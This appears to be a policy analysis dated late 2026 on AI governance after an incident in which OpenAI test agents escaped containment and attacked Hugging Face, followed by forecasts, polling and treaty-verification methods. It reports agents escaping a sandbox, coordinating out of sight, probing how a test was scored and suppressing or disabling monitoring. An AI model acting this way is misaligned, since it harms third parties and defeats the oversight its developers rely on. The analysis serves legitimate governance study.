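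In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That argument has some merit, since the administration had already temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026). The US government can evidently stop a model when it wants to. But if it relies on unpublished rules, companies can't know in advance what would lead to a ban, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are acting on safety grounds or settling a quarrel.

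Members of Congress have drafted several bills. One, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. Three other drafts would all weaken state laws in exchange for federal rules:

- In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
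- Senate negotiators wanted to give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also override state AI laws.
- Anthropic circulated a confidential bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported that month. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

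States have also passed their own laws. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Republican and Democratic legislators kept making them (Levy 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*). Most of these laws deal with narrower subjects such as chatbots.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the main exception. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and send it summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Starting in January 2027, a similar New York law will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

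China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before they open it to the public. Regulators there can stop a launch, which American officials have no general power to do. However, Chinese regulators mostly check for content the state forbids. A Chinese framework published in September 2025 does discuss loss of human control over AI, but it isn't binding.

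All these rules are weakest inside a company's own laboratory. China's registration rules don't apply to models that the public cannot use. The EU's act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, although the Commission expects developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout development. California's law covers internal use, but it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing a test, and nobody was hurt.

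### What an outside reviewer can establish

A legal power to inspect is useful only if inspectors can reach a conclusion. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and its review is a good indication of how much inspectors can determine. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims that people did not intend).

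Such a claim might be true for three main reasons. The models may not be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the company's safeguards may catch them if they try, or training may have given them acceptable aims. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, a reason that weakens with each more capable model.

METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic also agreed to show METR examples that it left out of the public version, which METR could not have seen otherwise. These made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

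If nobody can show with confidence whether a model is safe, the result under the American bills would depend largely on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's bill would put that burden on the government, which would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. After a review like METR's, the government would probably lose. If developers instead had to prove that their models were safe, many might lose, including some whose models were harmless.

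### The break-in and the first investigations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, while OpenAI said its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

At first the attack seemed to be the work of one or two agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported METR's later finding that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly. The newspaper reported that the attack lasted six days, but California later said in a lawsuit that the intrusion took about two and a half.

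The White House said it was monitoring the situation. On 29 July Trump told a reporter, "We're looking at controls," but added that the United States must not come second to China, which he said had "virtually no controls" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). Trump was wrong about China, which regulates the public release of AI more strictly than the United States does, though his claim would have been closer to the truth if he had meant internal testing.

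Anthropic then disclosed that some of its own models had hacked into three companies' systems. The Jerusalem Post reported that Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters blamed the limited federal response on his ties to the technology industry. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general joined a coalition of states that demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

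A week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, The Decoder reported. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI then let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood work at its offices for six days. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could remove material from the report, but the researchers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

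Outside access changed the explanation of why the agents had acted. Hugging Face thought they wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored, and Cotra said that they kept coordinating after they had found the answers, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). If the agents had wanted only the answers, storing them more securely might have prevented a repeat, but researchers told Axios that better security alone would not be enough.

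OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, but it had still not disclosed some matters (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had coincided in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

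The panel considered it a reassuring explanation that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem companies know how to fix. It was more worried that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody intended, leading them to break safety instructions on purpose and hide what they do. If so, today's safeguards might fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it didn't find the lack of a prediction reassuring.

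### Calls to slow down and the antitrust problem

In July, employees of frontier developers were already asking for a way to slow AI progress. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools this would require. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. They argue that AI may soon automate AI research and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The statement doesn't mention the break-in, so it is weak evidence that the accident changed their minds.

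The attack had a clearer effect on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but in an essay on 12 September he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing ability to build better AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the benefits of a slower pace would outweigh the drawbacks, and said companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

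Trump said on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Boak reported. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on a law and that Trump still opposed regulation.

Without a new law, American antitrust law makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Any developer may slow down by itself, but competitors generally may not agree to hold back their products. A mutual promise would be the obvious way to build the trust that a stag hunt requires, but making one risks a lawsuit.

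On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

The lawsuit may be weaker than it sounds, because American courts usually protect companies that jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would reduce competition, and the employees' statement is such a request. A private understanding about when to train the next model would be much riskier. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts it had consulted. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. That guidance might be enough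 if it specified which kinds of safety talks were legal.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and have a committee of each board review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these measures.

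Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it, though the accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". On the same day, Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology.

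The promise of independent audits is the most valuable part. METR's two investigations suggest that an auditor with good access can find things that a company's public statements leave out. But a company that can ignore its auditor, or replace one it dislikes, may learn a lot without changing anything. Rugaber and colleagues also quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing.

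The break-in did not lead to a law that autumn either. Talks between Republican and Democratic senators had stalled by the time of the accord, and it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the principles in an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". This is a fairly clear example of the slow institutions that pessimists complain about.

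### California goes to court

California announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The New York Times had reported in September that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the break-in, and that executives pressed for faster testing.

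Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, though it had made only 27 of those cases public. METR had studied one incident in depth with OpenAI's consent, while the state, which could demand records, learned how many others there had been.

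Bonta also cited OpenAI's own disclosures. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It listed the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR's earlier findings support the claim that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. But similar accidents at competitors don't excuse inadequate precautions, and they strengthen the case for rules that cover all the laboratories.

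The lawsuit relies on two older, broader laws instead of California's new frontier AI act. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the practices he alleges.

He also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total depends mostly on how a court defines a violation. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, about what OpenAI takes in every five minutes. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. An order to change the company's testing could matter more than either sum.

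Courts are slow, however. Californian local governments' nuisance case against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended in 2019. OpenAI might settle much sooner, but if it doesn't, a final judgment could concern models that nobody uses any more.

Private lawsuits give AI companies some reason to prevent accidents even if Congress never acts, because the companies may have to pay for the damage. The plaintiffs in a class action over the break-in argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its AI. The incentive is weak, though, when the potential damage is more than the company could pay.

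### How much had changed by December

The response was fast compared with those to many earlier disasters:

| Response | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Independent investigation published | 36 |
| UN panel's brief | 62 |
| White House accord | 70 |
| California's lawsuit | 118 |

After Lehman Brothers failed, bank regulators took more than two years to publish new capital standards. Preparation helped after the July 2026 break-in, as in earlier cases, because METR was already investigating such behaviour and the UN had appointed its panel in February.

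What people outside the companies knew improved the most. In June, they could treat a coordinated attack by escaped agents as speculation. By December, they had a detailed outside account of one, and they could learn from California's complaint that OpenAI had reported many more losses of control to investigators than to the public.

Institutions changed much less. Companies promised audits and board committees, and states showed they could apply old laws to a new kind of accident. The most ambitious federal steps, the June directives, came before the break-in. The August framework probably grew out of those directives, so the break-in deserves little credit for it.

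AI companies' binding duties barely changed after the break-in. By 5 December, 137 days after the disclosure, no government was publicly known to have adopted a law or regulation because of it. Governments took 153 days after the 1986 Chernobyl accident to adopt two conventions, so it is too early to say that they have been slower this time. But they spent part of those 153 days negotiating a text, whereas in November 2026 the president of the country that would have to act first said he would not allow strong regulation.

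The break-in helped people outside the companies notice danger, as the hopeful reading suggests. But governments gained little power to make a developer do anything about it, so the sceptical reading is stronger on enforcement.

One reason may be that the accident did so little damage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. Jackson expects AI to make such accidents common, and suggests that minor ones can be a good sign because they show that people are learning. But minor accidents are also the easiest for politicians to ignore. A worse accident might have led to a law.

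One incident cannot show how governments would respond to a disaster with many victims, how a different president would have handled the break-in, or how much of the autumn's activity would have happened without it. Amodei was worried about AI that improves AI as well as about the attack, and some members of Congress were drafting bills before July. The 80 incidents also do not give a rate at which agents escape control, because the published figures do not include the number of tests OpenAI ran. A more careful company that recorded every minor failure could report a higher number.

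The next evidence may come from the new Congress, which meets in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that November's elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Congress could require developers to report any loss of control within days, even if it happens during an internal test or hurts no one. That would close the gap the break-in exposed and give Washington reports to send through its channel to Beijing.

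## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

Some well-informed people expect AGI in 2028 and others in 2050. If Congress took two years to pass a law on reporting AI accidents, the law would arrive well before AGI in 2050 but probably too late for AGI in 2028.

### When AGI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events). It asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

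The institute defined AGI as an AI system on sale to the public that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did. The median chance was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

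The 2050 date overstates the experts' confidence because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The same method gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

The heads of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg.

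Other estimates fall in between. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between April and July, of 111 security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when "weakly general" AI will arrive, meaning a single system that can pass a short list of tests, including a conversation test and a video game. Their estimate appears on the Metaculus page *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, beside an older question.

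| Who | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | May 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Security practitioners | "AGI-like" systems | 63% of them expect it by 2032, 80% by 2035 |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats 90% of professionals | 2047, if before 2100 |
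| AI experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain part of the gap, since Legg's milestone is much easier to reach than the panel's. But Hassabis expects AGI about twenty years earlier than the median expert, even though he has suggested a test that is in some ways harder than anything the panel required. The test is whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

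Hassabis and Legg know what their company's unreleased models can do, but the company also benefits when investors and recruits believe that AGI is close. In 2011, Legg was already giving even odds of human-level AI by 2028, so he didn't come up with that date recently to promote the company.

There is some evidence that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. If the experts had thought such a solution equally likely in every year until one came, their forecast implied only about a 9% chance of one by the end of 2026.

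The panel's experts also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours (the median forecast). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Mathematics and software suit AI unusually well, though, because answers are easy to check. An expert could have underestimated progress in both and still be right that AI will take decades to master every office job.

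Governments may need to be ready well before AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Such a system could speed up AI research while still unable to do most other jobs. The forecast dates are slightly earlier than those in the project's previous update.

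### Forecasts of treaties and laws

Forecasts of AI governance are much scarcer than forecasts of AI itself, and often come from small groups of volunteers. Two of the more relevant ones appear on Metaculus as links beside other questions, including *US restricts compute before 2026?* Metaculus also covers treaties more broadly in *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), and American rules in *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*.

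In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, an expert panel estimated when a government would stop a company from releasing a model. People can bet on a similar question about American law at Kalshi, a prediction market. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows Kalshi's prices.

| Event | Chance | Date of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | 9% | June 2026 | Metaculus, 144 forecasters |
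| They sign an "AGI-limiting treaty" before 2030 | 5% | June 2026 | Metaculus, 110 forecasters |
| They are both party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" | 17% by 2030, 25% by 2035, 42% by 2040 | August 2025 | Metaculus |
| The US enacts an AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | 21% | July 2026 | Metaculus, 820 forecasters |
| A bill restricting AI products becomes US law by 1 January 2027 | 32% | March 2026 | Kalshi, via Solflare |
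| The US, UK or EU restricts a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | May to June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert |

Forecasts depend on the exact wording of the question. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed two nearly identical questions about a US-China treaty by 2030. Forecasters gave a 26% chance that both countries would sign one but only 16% that both would be party to one. Some gap makes sense because governments can sign a treaty without ratifying it. Kalshi's question about American law is also easier to satisfy than it looks, since a ban on using chatbots for one purpose would count.

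The 9% and 5% forecasts came after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold talks on AI, but before the July break-in and the September agreement on an incident channel. Forecasters may have changed their minds since.

Governments can also act in ways that forecasting questions don't cover. On 12 June, two days after the panel's survey on releases closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was one of the strongest steps any government had taken against a frontier model, but it had no effect on whether the forecast came true. It did not count as restricting a release because the models were already out.

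Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* showed a 23% chance of an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033, but this figure is nearly worthless as evidence because the market had few traders and they were betting play money. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a possible source of better forecasts, has closed, according to a notice on its page for *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020).

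The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, contacted a larger group between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses, which Brandt and Segal describe in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents rated how coherent international AI governance would be by 2035. The questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, defined full coherence as all major countries following common, enforced rules. More than 80% expected governance to be closer to complete fragmentation than to full coherence. Only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI.

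If a binding international framework did emerge, the largest group of respondents expected a US-China agreement to be behind it. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. Brandt and Segal's shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describes this as 70% calling an accident the most likely trigger for change. However, respondents rated each possible event separately and were not asked which was most likely, and a treaty also scored above 70%.

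These respondents know more about institutions than about AI. Of those who described their background, 73% said they were familiar with international relations and 39% with the technical side of AI. Most were based in North America, and 41% were 65 or older. AI experts usually have the opposite weakness, since few have negotiated a treaty or run a regulator. Most of the security practitioners have worked inside government, so it matters that they also had little confidence in institutions. They named slow responses, legal frameworks and poor coordination as the biggest gaps in America's defences against AI threats. But neither survey used a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the survey of practitioners.

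### How much of the disagreement is about time

If the United States and China opened treaty talks in January 2027, a treaty would take effect in early 2029 at the speed of the Montreal Protocol, in mid-2031 at the speed of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2044 at the speed of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only the fastest of the three might be in time if Hassabis is right about when AGI will arrive, but all three would be if the median expert is right. Two people who agree on how long a treaty would take could therefore still disagree about whether it would come in time.

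The Forecasting Research Institute came close to measuring the effect of time by asking the same people about two different futures. In one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years:

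| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert's estimate of the risk over the longer periods is about five times higher if AI progress is rapid, partly because AI would then be more capable, and so more dangerous, at any given date. But both optimists and pessimists also wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

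Panellists who imagined the same rapid progress still disagreed about the danger. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before anything so deadly happened, in line with the optimists' argument that people learn from accidents. That argument is harder to rely on if AGI arrives early. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. That implies a chance of about 31% by 2035 and about 15% by 2031. If AGI arrives before 2030, there may well be no accident of that size to learn from first, though rapid progress would presumably make accidents happen sooner too.

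More time before AGI also leaves more time for a war. Nearly 450 strategists and foresight specialists described the world they expected in ten years for the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, and 40% foresaw another world war (*Welcome to 2036*, 2026). In the CFR survey, 53% said a conflict between the United States and China would fragment AI governance. A government that puts off an agreement because it expects AGI in 2050 is also counting on relations not getting much worse.

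### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults, according to AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly*. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans shared this view around the start of June. AP-NORC reported in October that most adults still thought AI was developing too fast.

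In two polls from 2025, most respondents put AI safety ahead of faster development. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, commissioned a poll of about 3,100 adults. In it, 80% preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults, and 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Neither question mentioned China or a treaty.

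An agreement with China would face a particular problem of trust. In early 2025, Pew polled people in 25 countries, including 28,333 adults outside the United States, as Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) describes. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports how many trusted each power to regulate AI effectively:

| Power | Median trust, 25 countries | Median distrust | Americans who trust it | Americans who don't |
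|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% | 76% |

People therefore have the least trust in the two countries whose agreement matters most. An American president could hardly ask voters to take China's word that it is showing restraint, and would need to show them some form of verification. But more people trust China than distrust it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, and in 19 countries people under 35 trust it more than people over 50 do.

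Pew did not poll in China, but in a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's online panel was more urban and educated than China as a whole, and respondents may be reluctant to criticise something their government promotes. Enthusiasm for AI products is also weak evidence of whether people would support limits on the most dangerous models.

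Public demand can build governance capacity because legislators are more likely to fund regulators and give them legal powers if they expect to win votes by doing so. But people can support a policy in a poll without caring enough to vote on it. In the early 1980s, polls regularly found that around 70% of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, and about a million people marched in New York in June 1982. President Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984. He signed the INF Treaty three years later, and historians still disagree about how much the protesters influenced that decision. The foreign policy experts in the CFR survey were also divided about the effect of large protests against AI, with 44% expecting them to make governance more coherent and 35% expecting them to make little difference.

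Young Americans are also quickly becoming more negative about AI. Gallup found that 47% of American adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 36% a year earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) found little change among adults of all ages: 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50% in June 2025, in a sample of 3,488.

The federal government has done little so far to meet public demand for AI regulation, and Trump still opposes strong rules although about two thirds of Republicans think AI is moving too fast. In all 50 states, worry about too little AI regulation outweighs worry about too much, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*. State politicians have been more responsive, and California and New York have passed laws on frontier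 models, but states cannot negotiate a treaty with China.

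## Whether rivals could check that an agreement is kept

Most Americans don't trust China to regulate AI, so they would want evidence that it was keeping an agreement. Chinese leaders would want the same evidence about the United States. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that countries might refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. Verification makes restraint less risky, and it eases the commitment problem because a state can only punish cheating that it detects.

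The difficulty is that the evidence that would prove compliance often includes the secrets a state most wants to keep. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, took this into account when they judged which kinds of agreement states could verify:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
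| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen belongs in the bottom row. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Rules for data centres are more promising, and most engineering studies focus on them.

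### What inspectors would need to know

Inspectors would need to know who holds the chips, what large computers are doing and what the resulting models can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, turn this into a procedure. Each government first declares its large data centres and what it runs on them. Inspectors then have to confirm four things:

- The computers really did the work that the government declared.
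- That work, including the models it produced, obeys the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large data centres are missing from the list.

The last is the hardest to confirm, because inspectors would be looking for something that may not exist.

The procedure relies on chips because they are physical objects from a few suppliers, whereas anyone can copy code and data. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips use.

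### The main methods

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Chips missing from declared sites | Where a country's computing power is and who owns it | Feasible for new chips, harder for existing ones |
| Inspecting declared data centres | Extra chips, tampering, hidden rooms | Layouts and equipment | Ready, but labour-intensive |
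| Hardware that records its workload | Undeclared or misdescribed work | Models, data and code, unless well protected | Needs development and testing |
| Re-running samples of training | False accounts of how a developer made a model | Models, data and code, but only to a shared computer | Needs development and testing |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Whatever spies happen to find | Already in use |
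| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Secrets that staff reveal by accident | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre and visit a random sample to confirm the records. Chips already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch used public information and looked only for large sites, so governments could probably do better.

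Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as less invasive than on-site inspection, but also less established. It also suggests that governments use export controls to try out methods for a later international agreement. That would give them useful experience, but China may distrust equipment that Americans first developed to enforce restrictions on it.

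**Inspecting declared data centres.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, and the INF Treaty shows that rivals can accept them at sensitive sites. Inspectors can't be everywhere all the time, so they could leave cameras that reveal tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants. Walking through a data centre lets inspectors count the chips but not see what they are computing.

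A chip could record its own workload by signing a certificate that states which model, code and data it used. Some AI chips already have the security features this requires, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar features. Neither government would trust chips the other side had designed. If the features proved insecure, replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

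Separate devices could instead copy the data that passes between chips or measure the chips' power use. Engineers could attach some of these devices to existing equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes work on a device that records data entering and leaving a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust.

Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install separate devices after as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. The most thorough devices would require changes to the hardware around the chips, and precise monitoring could take millions of devices, one for every chip. A working prototype could therefore exist years before a system that covers a whole country.

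Rivals could check an agreement by re-running samples of a developer's training. The developer would first hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from its training records. The string doesn't reveal the records, but it would no longer match them if the developer altered them later. Inspectors would then pick random segments of the training. A neutral data centre, which both governments had helped build and guard, would repeat those segments and report only whether the results matched the records.

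If 5% of the segments are false and inspectors re-run 60 chosen at random, the chance that they catch at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment, but Baker and colleagues list better tests for fabricated records among the unsolved problems.

Inspectors could also use the neutral data centre to test what a model can do, such as whether it gives useful help with biological weapons. They could confirm that a model had passed the agreed tests, but that would not prove the tests were good enough. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR found the company's evidence inadequate for ruling out misalignment.

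Governments can use spying to check on a rival without its consent. The West got its decisive evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may not want to publish evidence that would reveal its source, and other countries can't easily check what it tells them.

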